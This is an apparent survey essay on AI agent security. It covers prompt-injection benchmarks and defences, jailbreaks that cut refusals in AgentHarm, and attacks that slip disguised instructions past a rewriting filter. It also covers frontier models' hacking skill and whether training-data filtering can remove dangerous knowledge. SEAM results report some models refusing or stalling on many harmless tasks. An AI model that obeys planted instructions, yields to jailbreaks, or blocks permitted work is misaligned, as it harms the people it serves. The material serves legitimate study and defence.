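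The system also blocked 6 of 54 harmless operations, or 11.1%. Jing says this happened because the approval rules allowed work in a temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed writing only in the agent's working folder. Better settings might therefore allow some of these operations.

The 11.1% figure is for single operations, but a job usually takes several, so the share of jobs blocked may differ. If a job took ten operations and each had an independent 11.1% chance of being blocked, only about 31% of jobs would finish without a block. Real blocks aren't independent, because one misconfigured folder can cause them all, and an agent can sometimes find another way to do the job.

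Simply telling a model to ask for approval before doing anything dangerous worked badly. With that instruction, GPT-6 Astra let through all 59 disguised attacks in a sample, and Claude Opus 5 let through 53. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission to proceed, so these results overstate how recklessly the models would act with a person watching.

In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested agents without adding such controls. They connected four models to 122 real tools for managing cloud servers, databases, email and files, then planted attacks in what the agents read. On average, 84.80% of the attacks succeeded.

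Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents that chose each step as they went, compared with 79.05% against agents that first wrote a plan. The improvement is small because the agents could still depart from the plan after reading the attacker's text, which CaMeL doesn't allow. For one of the four models, DeepSeek-V3, planning first slightly raised the attack success rate.

### The results side by side

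The figures before and after each arrow are without and with the restriction.

| Study | Restriction | Attack success | Harmless work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Binding plan, with outsiders' text tracked across agents | 12.9% → 0.0%, average of five models | 67.6% → 35.5% of tasks, average of five models |
| Li and colleagues | Check of each action against the user's request | 100% → 8.1%, worst group of attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.8% → 72.1% of tasks |
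| Jing | Separate approval and a sandbox | 98.3% → 7.7% of disguised commands | 100% → 88.9% of single operations |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | 84.8%, average of four models | Not measured |

These figures don't support a ranking of the restrictions, because the studies used different models and attacks and counted different things. Jing starts from commands that someone has already written, so an agent never has to be fooled into writing them. Li and colleagues report results for their most effective group of attacks, while Peters-Gill and colleagues average over all of theirs.

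The results for CaMeL in two of the studies show how much these choices matter. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks on CaMeL succeeded at most 0.5% of the time with any model. In the tests by Li and colleagues, also based on AgentDojo, the most successful group of attacks on CaMeL with GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 36.09% of the time. PACE beat CaMeL on both security and utility with all three models in Li and colleagues' tests. That comparison is fairer than one across studies because the models and attacks were the same, although PACE's designers ran it.

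### Broken tests and weak attackers

Some of AgentDojo's cases are also faulty. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that the attacker's text sometimes replaces information that the task requires, such as the amount on a bill. No agent can then complete the task, however well it resists the attack. They also found that some scoring is too strict. In one task, the agent has to send a colleague a summary of an article, and even if the summary is right, the agent fails unless the colleague's inbox ends up with exactly one new message.

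Correcting these faults raised the utility under attack of an undefended GPT-4o from 60.87% to 72.19%. The missing information can't explain the losses that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured, because those runs involved no attacks, but overly strict scoring could still have affected their results.

Agent Security Bench, one of the eight benchmarks in the PACE experiments, had a more serious fault. It gave the agent the attacker's tools even if the agent hadn't selected them, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. They recommend against using the original benchmark's figures in future evaluations.

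They also showed that a simple filter can get a perfect score. Their filter uses a language model to rewrite whatever a tool returns, leaving out anything that looks like an attack. It reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks to 0%. They then attacked the filter in the Slack suite with instructions disguised as trustworthy background information, which worked in 12.5% of cases. In the remaining cases, another language model studied the filter's reactions and revised its attacks up to ten times, which raised the total to 30%. The filter had to recognise each attack, so better disguises could get past it. CaMeL doesn't rely on recognising attacks, which is a better reason to trust it than its score of zero.

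The tasks are also short. AgentDojo's longest take up to 18 tool calls, and Zhang and colleagues' tasks need fewer than six tools on average. A working agent may do one job after another for hours. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that an attacker could plant text telling such an agent to wait until a later task gives it the tools the attacker wants. AgentDojo starts every task afresh, so it can't test for this attack.

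Hijacking benchmarks also don't measure the damage an agent does by mistake, which can fall without any added restriction. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) repeated a 2024 test of 690 office tasks. The best agent in 2024, which used GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks and did unintended harm, such as emailing the wrong person, in 26%. Claude Fable 5 completed 98% and did harm in 1.9%. The most capable models in this test also did the least accidental harm. But office tasks may be a mild test. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), where each programming task has a specific harmful outcome to avoid, agents completed more than 95% of tasks on average but had trouble avoiding that harm.

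### When the user is the attacker

AgentDojo assumes that the user is honest, so it can't measure misuse, such as the dishonest employee's payment to a secret account.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is the first benchmark for agents whose users openly ask for harm that takes several steps. It has 110 malicious requests, or 440 with variations in wording and detail, in 11 categories that include fraud, harassment and cybercrime. The agent works with simulated tools, so its actions have no real effects. It earns credit under human-written rules for each part of the task, such as contacting the right person, and a language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is convincing.

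Each malicious request is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. In one pair, the malicious request is to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport, while the harmless one is to find a consulate's website and report a lost passport. Both tasks require the agent to search, read a page and send an email with someone's personal details.

Comparing the twins separates what a model can do from what it is willing to do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested in 2024, refused 85.2% of the malicious requests. With a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, it refused only 16.7%. It scored 81.9% on the malicious tasks it then attempted and 82% on the harmless ones. The model already had the skill to do tasks it had been refusing, and the jailbreak did not reduce that skill.

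The model is old and the tasks were deliberately easy, but the comparison supports the claim that useful and harmful work use much the same skills. It is weaker evidence about the hardest cases of misuse, because AgentHarm's requests are explicitly malicious, whereas the employee with the secret account would just ask the agent to pay a supplier.

Many agents still behave unsafely in more recent tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes SafePro, a 2026 benchmark of 275 professional tasks from 51 occupations. Most models behaved unsafely on it about half the time or more. Many of them could recognise what was unsafe but didn't apply that knowledge when acting as agents.

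An extra safety check may not help if it relies on the model's own reluctance. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) describes a test of one such check on seven models, using requests from AgentHarm. Models that almost never refused on their own carried out the harmful task before the check could react.

*SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. Some tasks require a harmful step, and each of these has a matching harmless version. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, and a group labelled "flagship" models took the harmful step in 70.9% to 91.6% of cases when they acted without reasoning first. Reasoning lowered this to between 17.5% and 51.9%. The models completed 91.8% to 99.6% of the harmless versions, except for one older model that often failed at ordinary tasks too.

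Five proprietary models did much less harm, but three of them completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless counterparts of the harmful tasks. Claude Opus 5 stopped on 23.8% to 32.5% of harmless tasks, depending on its settings. GPT-6.1 Sol, at a high-effort setting, carried out the harmful action in only 0.2% of cases, but it rarely refused. In 93% of the runs on harmful tasks, it repeated itself without making progress until it reached the step limit.

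## Can dangerous skills be removed while useful ones stay?

A model that refuses a harmful task may still have the skill to do it. In AgentHarm, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had the skill once a jailbreak got past its refusals. A developer might prefer a model that never had the skill, and could try to make one by leaving certain text out of the training data or by giving the model no practice at certain tasks. A developer can also train a finished model to do badly on a topic, which researchers call unlearning.

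All of these depend on whether the dangerous skill can be removed without losing useful ones. Developers have tried this mainly with computer hacking and knowledge about biological weapons, and so far it has worked better for biology.

### Hacking skill that nobody set out to teach

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's hacking skill as the main reason and calls that skill inherently dual-use, because it helps people attack software as well as defend it. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure software that many others rely on.

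In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for its cybersecurity skills. They attribute those skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model better at both patching security flaws and exploiting them.

Anthropic's models improved abruptly at writing exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw to make software do something its owner doesn't allow. Anthropic first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws it had found in part of the Firefox web browser, and Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to look for a serious flaw overnight, and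 they had a working exploit by morning.

We should expect programming and hacking skills to be linked, because a security flaw is usually an ordinary programming mistake that an attacker can use. To repair the online shop's checkout, an agent has to work out which inputs make the page fail and why. Someone trying to break into the shop has to work out much the same thing. A model that couldn't do this would be bad at debugging, so few programmers would want it.

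Even if Mythos Preview was not explicitly trained to hack, it may have drawn heavily on security material in its training data. Language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, including security textbooks, reports of old flaws and the patches that fixed them. Mythos Preview is good evidence that a developer who builds a model that excels at programming will by default get one that is also capable of hacking, but it is weaker evidence that developers couldn't separate the two skills if they tried.

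The UK AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

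The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of the model soon completed every simulation AISI then had.

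### Finding a flaw and using it

Hacking skill includes at least two abilities, finding a flaw in software and developing an exploit for it. An attacker who has found a flaw still has to use it to break in and reach the target. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on each ability.

On exploits, the research group combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 3 to 13 months, but even a 3-month lead is a clear jump.

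The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Mythos Preview's release, but also with a great deal of new funding for the search, including up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

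Anthropic's own tests fit this account. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Every model tested could trigger the flaws it was given. Under the standard setup, only Mythos Preview could use any of them to take full control of the program, and it did so with 21. On a broader set of 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview wrote 157 working exploits in two-hour attempts, while Opus 4.6 wrote 15.

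General improvement can produce such a leap because a complete exploit takes many steps, all of which have to succeed. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps, with no second tries. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 12% of its exploits, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 54%. A moderate gain in reliability, of the kind that also helps an agent with long programming jobs, can therefore look like an entirely new skill.

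A model that could find software flaws but not exploit them would help defenders much more than attackers, but it would be less useful to defenders than a model that could do both. Defenders write exploits to prove that a suspected flaw is real and to show how much damage it could do. Epoch AI credits part of Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms to its skill at exploitation. A model without that skill would raise more false alarms, and someone would have to check them.

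### Holding back the training

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. Anthropic says that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking skills, that is, to lower them while leaving other skills alone. It also says the model is notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks.

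The scores are consistent with a modest success. Gentic.news reports that Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known security flaws, compared with 73.8% for Opus 4.6. The same article reports that Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing faults in real software. Coding improved while this measure of hacking barely changed, and gentic.news calls the flat score a policy choice.

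One benchmark can't establish that. Opus 4.7 also fell by 4.4 percentage points on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and nobody claims that drop was deliberate. Some of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to act on, and Anthropic later dropped the benchmark because the best models were scoring close to the maximum. It also tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw, which Opus 4.6 could already do well, and is weak evidence of whether it can build a full exploit. On a separate test using programs that hold digital money, Cheng and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 was the only model besides Mythos Preview that could exploit one of the 12 targets. Measuring what the reduction achieved would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a model trained the same way but without the reduction.

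Anthropic took a simpler approach with Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and did not deliberately train the model on security tasks. Quartz (2026) reports that the company had done the same with the previous version, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives hacking test results for both models and for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The company ran these tests with its safeguards switched off, so they measure the models' abilities, not whether the models would refuse.

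| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model caused a security-relevant crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Targets in that test where it took full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete exploits for known V8 flaws | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated attacks with several stages | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |
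| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repairs) | 69.2% | 79.2% | 80% (Fable 5) |
| FrontierCode (changes to real projects) | 46.5% | 53.4% | 53.5% (Fable 5) |

For the coding tests, the last column gives Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class on general release.

Opus 5 programs about as well as Fable 5 and causes crashes about as often as Mythos 5, but it writes fewer complete exploits. This is the best evidence from Anthropic's models that a model can program well without being equally good at exploitation. The size of the gap depends on the test. In the open-source test, Opus 5 took full control of fewer than a third as many targets as Mythos 5, but for V8 it wrote three quarters as many complete exploits.

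SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents this gap as a deliberate result of not training Opus 5 on offensive tasks. But Anthropic also says that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview in these skills, and Mythos Preview was far better at exploitation than any model before it. Leaving out the training is therefore not enough to prevent the skill, and something else must explain at least part of the gap. Opus 5 is a cheaper model than the Mythos line, and it may be less reliable over the long chains of steps that exploits require. If so, the next general improvement will shrink the gap, even if no one trains the model on offensive tasks.

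The comparison with Opus 4.8 supports the same conclusion. Neither version had deliberate security training, but between the two, the SWE-bench Pro score rose by 10 percentage points and the number of working Firefox exploits rose sixfold.

The UK institute also tested early versions of Opus 5, and in those tests the gap nearly disappears. On the 32-step company network, the model completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as the Mythos models. No model has completed the attack on a newer network with some basic defences. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any other model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. These networks contain weaknesses that are common in real companies, such as outdated software and reused passwords, and getting through them takes more planning and persistence than original exploits. A model can therefore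 lag at the most specialised part of hacking and still be capable of attacking a small, badly defended firm.

### What Moonshot took out of Kimi

The Chinese company Moonshot went further and removed material. It had a stronger reason to, because it publishes its models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately, where Moonshot can't watch for suspicious requests, refuse service or withdraw the model. The Decoder quotes the UK institute's warning that the growing hacking skills of such models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

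Moonshot removed security-related data from the training text for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November 2026. It also removed such data from the exercises used in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Moonshot wanted to make the model worse at finding and exploiting flaws while keeping its general programming skills. The model scored 81% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the data left in.

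This is a better experiment than either of Anthropic's, because Moonshot compared two versions of the same model. Removing the security material doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which is a large effect by that measure. But Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored only 33%. The new model therefore gained 48 percentage points even with the material removed, about five sixths of the 57.5 points it would have gained otherwise.

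Some of that remainder may come from security text that the filter missed, but much of it probably comes from ordinary programming material. A model trained on millions of corrections to faulty code will learn what faulty code looks like, even if no document in the collection mentions an attacker. The company would have to delete the material that teaches debugging to remove that knowledge.

It is less clear how much the removal reduced general programming skill. Constantin reports that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro a rival to the best American models at coding, which suggests the loss was tolerable. Measuring the loss would require comparing K3.1 Pro with the unfiltered Kimi.

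Moonshot's stated goal was also relative. It wanted to avoid releasing weights that would be more capable of cyberattacks than the best existing models. But those models mostly belong to American companies that keep their weights private and can block a customer. A slightly weaker published model may be more useful to a criminal, who can run it without anyone's permission and retrain it on whatever Moonshot left out.

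Kimi K3 may be an example of unintended separation. The Decoder reports that it was well behind American models at exploits, and links this to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If the accusation is true, K3's training data would have included plenty of Fable's programming but little of its hacking, because Fable normally won't write exploits for its users. The jump from 33% to 90.5% in the next unfiltered version suggests such a gap doesn't last.

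### Leaving biology out of the training text

Knowledge of biological weapons looks easier to remove. Much of the danger lies in particular facts, which appear in a small share of the text a model might read. A model doesn't need these facts to write software or summarise a contract, and it can't easily work them out from first principles, because many came from laboratory experiments.

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained some on ordinary text and others on filtered text. The filter used a list of technical terms to find documents that might be relevant, then a small language model to select which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

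The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

They then tried to put the knowledge back, as someone who had downloaded the weights might. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of further training. Most unlearning is just as easy to undo, because it tends to make facts the model has already stored hard to reach but doesn't erase them. The filtered models had no such facts to restore, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best of the other methods withstood.

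Resistance here means that relearning is slow but still possible. The attack used less than 0.1% as much text as the original training, which used about 550 billion tokens. A well-funded group could afford that much computing, but it would also have to collect the text, and a group that already has a large library on the subject needs the model less.

An experiment at Anthropic had a weaker effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues used an automatic classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained new models on the remaining data. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. General skills, including coding, did not change significantly. The unfiltered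 model knew little about these weapons, scoring only 9 percentage points above guessing, so the experiment can't show how much filtering would reduce the knowledge of a model that knows the subject well.

Filtering out every training document that mentions a dangerous virus also removes a good deal of ordinary medicine, but a more lenient filter lets through dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless papers. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford propose filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a model can learn from most of a paper without learning from its dangerous passages. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove the model's knowledge of it while keeping the rest of biology.

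Token filtering reduced medical skill as much as document filtering did, with less loss of skill in the subjects meant to be kept. The effect also grew with model size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This is evidence against the worry that larger models will get better at filling in whatever the filter removed.

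All these models are small by current standards. Moonshot puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). That is more than 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A model that can prove open theorems may be able to reconstruct facts that a 1.8-billion-parameter model can't. The trend Rathi and Radford found is encouraging, but it would have to hold over a much wider range than they measured.

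### How a search tool brings the facts back

A model can use a fact it never learned in training if the fact is in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models text containing the missing information along with the questions, the models could still read and use it.

Suppose a filter removes every mention of a certain medicine from a model's training data. The model can then only guess the usual dose. But if an agent built on the model can search the web, it can find a page that gives the dose, and that page becomes part of the model's input. The model then only has to copy the number into its answer, which any model that can find a supplier's bank details in an invoice is able to do.

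The search tool is part of the agent's authority, so an owner who widens what the agent may read can undo a limit that the developer placed on its skill. The owner may not know, because the model would still lack the knowledge when tested without its tools. Search is among the first tools that most people would give an agent, because without it the agent can't find out about anything more recent than its training.

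Filtering can still help when an agent has web access. The agent can find only what people have published, and some expert knowledge has never been written down. A model that knows little about a subject will also be worse at choosing what to search for and judging whether sources are correct, and it may not notice when a procedure leaves out a step. These obstacles matter most when the user knows as little as the model does. An expert could supply the right documents, but also needs less help.

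A developer could also filter the search results, but that works only while the agent runs on the developer's computers. Filtering is meant to stop people who have downloaded the weights, and they can connect the model to any search engine or to their own documents.

### Do facts come away more easily than problem-solving?

Results so far suggest that specialised knowledge can be removed fairly cleanly but general problem-solving can't. Filtering lowered scores on dangerous biology to near the level of guessing, with no observed loss elsewhere, while Kimi still scored 81% on hacking after Moonshot's filtering. A plausible explanation is that facts sit in particular documents that a developer can delete, while skill at problem-solving builds up from almost everything a model reads and practises.

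The comparison is not entirely fair, because the biology tests consisted mostly of factual questions, while the hacking tests required models to complete a task. Deleting facts is bound to lower scores on factual questions. The filter might have looked far more effective if Moonshot had tested Kimi's recall of particular old attacks. If O'Brien and colleagues had tested models on planning and correcting a long series of experiments, their filter might have looked less effective, but a model of 6.9 billion parameters is too weak for a useful test of that kind.

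Work in biology requires solving problems as well as recalling facts. Opus 5 performed comparably to Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, which included modelling and designing genetic sequences, though other evidence led the company to judge Mythos 5 stronger in biology overall. Anthropic's safety policy treats help with known weapons separately from help with inventing new ones. Filtering training data should work better against the first danger, because the relevant facts are already written down. Filtering can't remove instructions for a weapon that doesn't exist yet, and a model might work towards one using the same skills that help it design a drug.

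Some hacking requires specialised knowledge. To take control of a modern browser, for example, an attacker must understand its defences, which most programmers never need to do. If the pattern holds within hacking too, writing exploits should be easier to hold back than finding flaws, and both should be easier to hold back than the general planning an agent needs to move through a network. Opus 5's results fit this order, with one exception. It trailed Mythos 5 at exploits, nearly matched it at causing crashes, and did about as well on the institute's company network. But it was well behind in the table's simulated multi-stage attacks, which also depend on planning. Mythos Preview also raises doubts about the pattern, because it became very good at exploits without explicit training in them. However, it had presumably read about browser defences, and nobody has shown that it would have done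 so well without that knowledge.

The pattern therefore looks right as a rule about what filtering can remove, but it doesn't divide neatly between biology and hacking. A better test would take two copies of a large model, remove the security material from one, and give both the same three jobs: repairing ordinary faults, finding security flaws and writing exploits. If the filtered copy lost only the ability to write exploits, a developer could sell it to programmers with little drawback. If it also got worse at ordinary repairs, the useful and dangerous skills would turn out to share a source. Moonshot has already trained two such copies of Kimi.

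## Can an agent help the right people without helping the wrong ones?

A developer who can't remove a dangerous skill might still try to limit its benefits to well-meaning people. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difficulty in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. They told Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to say things to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies, but it refused. They then wrote that they suspected a coworker of planning to do this to them, and asked what to expect. The model listed strategies, such as correcting someone in public over small things, so a bully can get the list by posing as a victim.

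They also explained the problem to the model. They presented the victim's question as a message from a stranger who might be lying, and asked for an answer that would help only a sincere person. The model replied that no answer could do that, but that it could come close by writing for the victim. It suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager. A bully has little use for this advice, but a real victim may have wanted the list as well. Mattsson and colleagues used game theory to find out whether a cleverer answer could avoid that loss.

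### A guard and a burglar read the same advice

In one model, the conflict between a defender and an attacker is a zero-sum game, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. Each chooses an action without seeing the other's choice. An AI that is much better at calculation than either player gives advice, and both can read it because the AI can't tell who is asking.

Suppose a guard can watch the front or the back door of a warehouse, and a burglar can try either one. The numbers are the guard's payoffs.

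| | Burglar tries the front | Burglar tries the back |
|---|---|---|
| Guard watches the front | 3 | −1 |
| Guard watches the back | −2 | 1 |

If the guard always watches the same door, the burglar will use the other, so the guard should choose at random. If the guard watches the front with probability p, the guard's average payoff is 5p − 2 when the burglar tries the front and 1 − 2p when the burglar tries the back. The lower of these two payoffs is highest when they are equal, at p = 3/7. By watching the front 3/7 of the time and the back 4/7, the guard earns 1/7 on average, whichever door the burglar tries.

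Now suppose the burglar hears this advice. The guard's best plan uses both doors, so the burglar's best plan must make both equally good for the guard. If the burglar tries the front with probability q₁ and the back with probability q₂, and v is the guard's average payoff, then

3q₁ − q₂ = v, −2q₁ + q₂ = v and q₁ + q₂ = 1.

The solution is q₁ = 2/7, q₂ = 5/7 and v = 1/7. The burglar has used advice about how to defend to work out the best way to attack.

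The theorem concerns games too large for the players to solve unaided, unlike the game with two doors. The hard part of solving a large game is finding which actions are worth using, and the defender's best plan reveals that. The attacker can see which actions the plan includes and which attacks do best against it, and then only has to solve some linear equations to find its own best plan. This works in almost every zero-sum game, with exceptions only where payoffs happen to tie in special ways.

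According to the theorem, an AI can't meet all of these conditions:

- In every game, its advice lets the defender work out the best defence.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out the best attack.
- Both players can get the advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve linear equations and any problem that the defender can solve. If the advice always lets the defender work out the best defence, the attacker can work it out from the same advice and then solve the equations to find the best attack. Any two of the conditions are compatible, because the AI can advise the defender in private, advise everybody, or advise nobody.

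An ordinary computer can solve these games fairly efficiently. They are "too large" only for the players in the theorem, who can solve only problems that divide well among many processors, and computer scientists believe that dividing the work can't speed up these games much. Mattsson and colleagues therefore add a game that is hard in a stronger sense. The defender divides guards of different strengths between two targets, and the attacker's best plan depends on whether the guards can split into two equally strong groups. This is easy to see for strengths of 4, 5, 6 and 7, because 4 + 7 = 5 + 6, but no known method is always fast for hundreds of large numbers. The defender's best plan uses an even split if there is one, so anyone who sees the plan learns whether one exists.

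The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out full help in every game, but it doesn't show how much help an AI would have to give up to keep attackers out of a particular game. The harm it describes may also be small. A guard who follows the advice still earns 1/7, however well informed the burglar is. In a larger game, the guard loses only the chance that the burglar would have picked a poor target. The advice does more harm to guards who never asked for it and now face a better-informed burglar.

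### When both players learn where the treasure is

An AI can also know facts that the players don't. Suppose a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one. A player who finds it alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both find it or neither does, each gets 1/2. Without advice, each player averages 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the attacker still guesses right half the time, so the defender averages ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4. If it tells both, they search the same place and each gets 1/2, the same as without advice, so in this game the advice helps the defender only if it is private.

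Revealing only some of the facts can help the defender more than revealing all of them. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations. In situations A and B, only the defender's choice affects who wins, and in C and D only the attacker's does. An AI that always announces the situation lets each player win in two of the four, so the defender averages 1/2. Suppose it announces A and B but otherwise reveals only that the situation is C or D. The defender still wins in A and B, while the attacker has to guess in C and D, so the defender averages 3/4. Private advice to the defender would do no better, because the attacker can't act on anything the AI reveals.

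Advice to keep notes and talk to a manager works roughly this way. Advising an online shop to require a second login step helps the shop and gives a thief very little. But much of what a security team wants to know would also help an attacker. A "proof of concept", for example, demonstrates that a software flaw is real. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports security executive Alex Stamos's view that proofs of concept can give attackers a blueprint for breaking in, but also help security teams understand how to protect their systems. Even where some facts help only one side, finding the best set of them to reveal can be a very hard computing problem.

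### Dropping the assumptions

Real conflicts are seldom zero-sum, since a burglary usually costs the victim more than it earns the burglar. Mattsson and colleagues don't claim that they are, but use zero-sum games because help and harm can be defined exactly in them. Relaxing this assumption doesn't always favour the defender. In one of their examples, firms are equally likely to have strong or weak security. Attackers can't tell which firms are strong, so they launch only minor attacks, and every firm gets a payoff of 2. Then an AI meant only to help firms becomes available. It can prove that a firm is strong, and does so whenever that helps the firm. Attackers leave the proven firms alone, and those firms get 3. But attackers now infer that a firm without proof is weak and launch a major attack on it, which leaves it with −10. The average payoff therefore falls from 2 to −3.5.

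The games also last one round, whereas a chatbot can ask follow-up questions. It could ask the supposed victim what the coworker has already said and how it felt, which a real victim should find easier to answer than a bully would. But a bully can invent a story, or behave well for several conversations before asking for something harmful. Such questions help only if the AI can check the answers or if keeping up the pretense takes more effort than the advice is worth.

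The theorem's most important assumption in practice is that the AI can't tell who is asking. If it could tell, it could help defenders with everything and refuse to help attackers, and the theorem would no longer apply. Mattsson and colleagues point out that companies already screen the users of their strongest models.

### Weighing harm prevented against use lost

Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI, including screening users, also hinders good ones. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, and propose two ratios for judging whether an attempt is worthwhile.

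Value Ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses caught) × (effect on the misuses caught / effect on the uses caught)

Multiplying the two gives the harm a restriction prevents divided by the value it destroys, so a restriction is worth having if the result is well above 1.

Suppose a model gets 1,000 legitimate security questions for every malicious one, and answering a malicious question does 500 times as much harm as answering a legitimate one does good. Answering them all would then do half as much harm as good, which is a Value Ratio of 0.5. A filter that blocks 90% of malicious questions and 5% of legitimate ones has a Targetedness Ratio of 18. Multiplying the two ratios gives 9, meaning the filter prevents nine times as much harm as the good it blocks, so it is well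 worth having. But it still blocks about 56 legitimate questions for every malicious one, because legitimate questions are so much more common.

The filter looks even better if blocked users can turn to a weaker model that is 80% as useful. Honest users lose only a fifth as much, and the product rises to 45, provided the weaker model doesn't help attackers. But if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, blocking them prevents little harm and the product falls towards zero.

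Nobody knows most of these numbers. Developers can count how often a filter blocks someone but not how many attacks it prevents, and one catastrophe could outweigh years of ordinary use. The ratios are more useful for comparing two restrictions on the same model than for deciding whether to restrict it at all.

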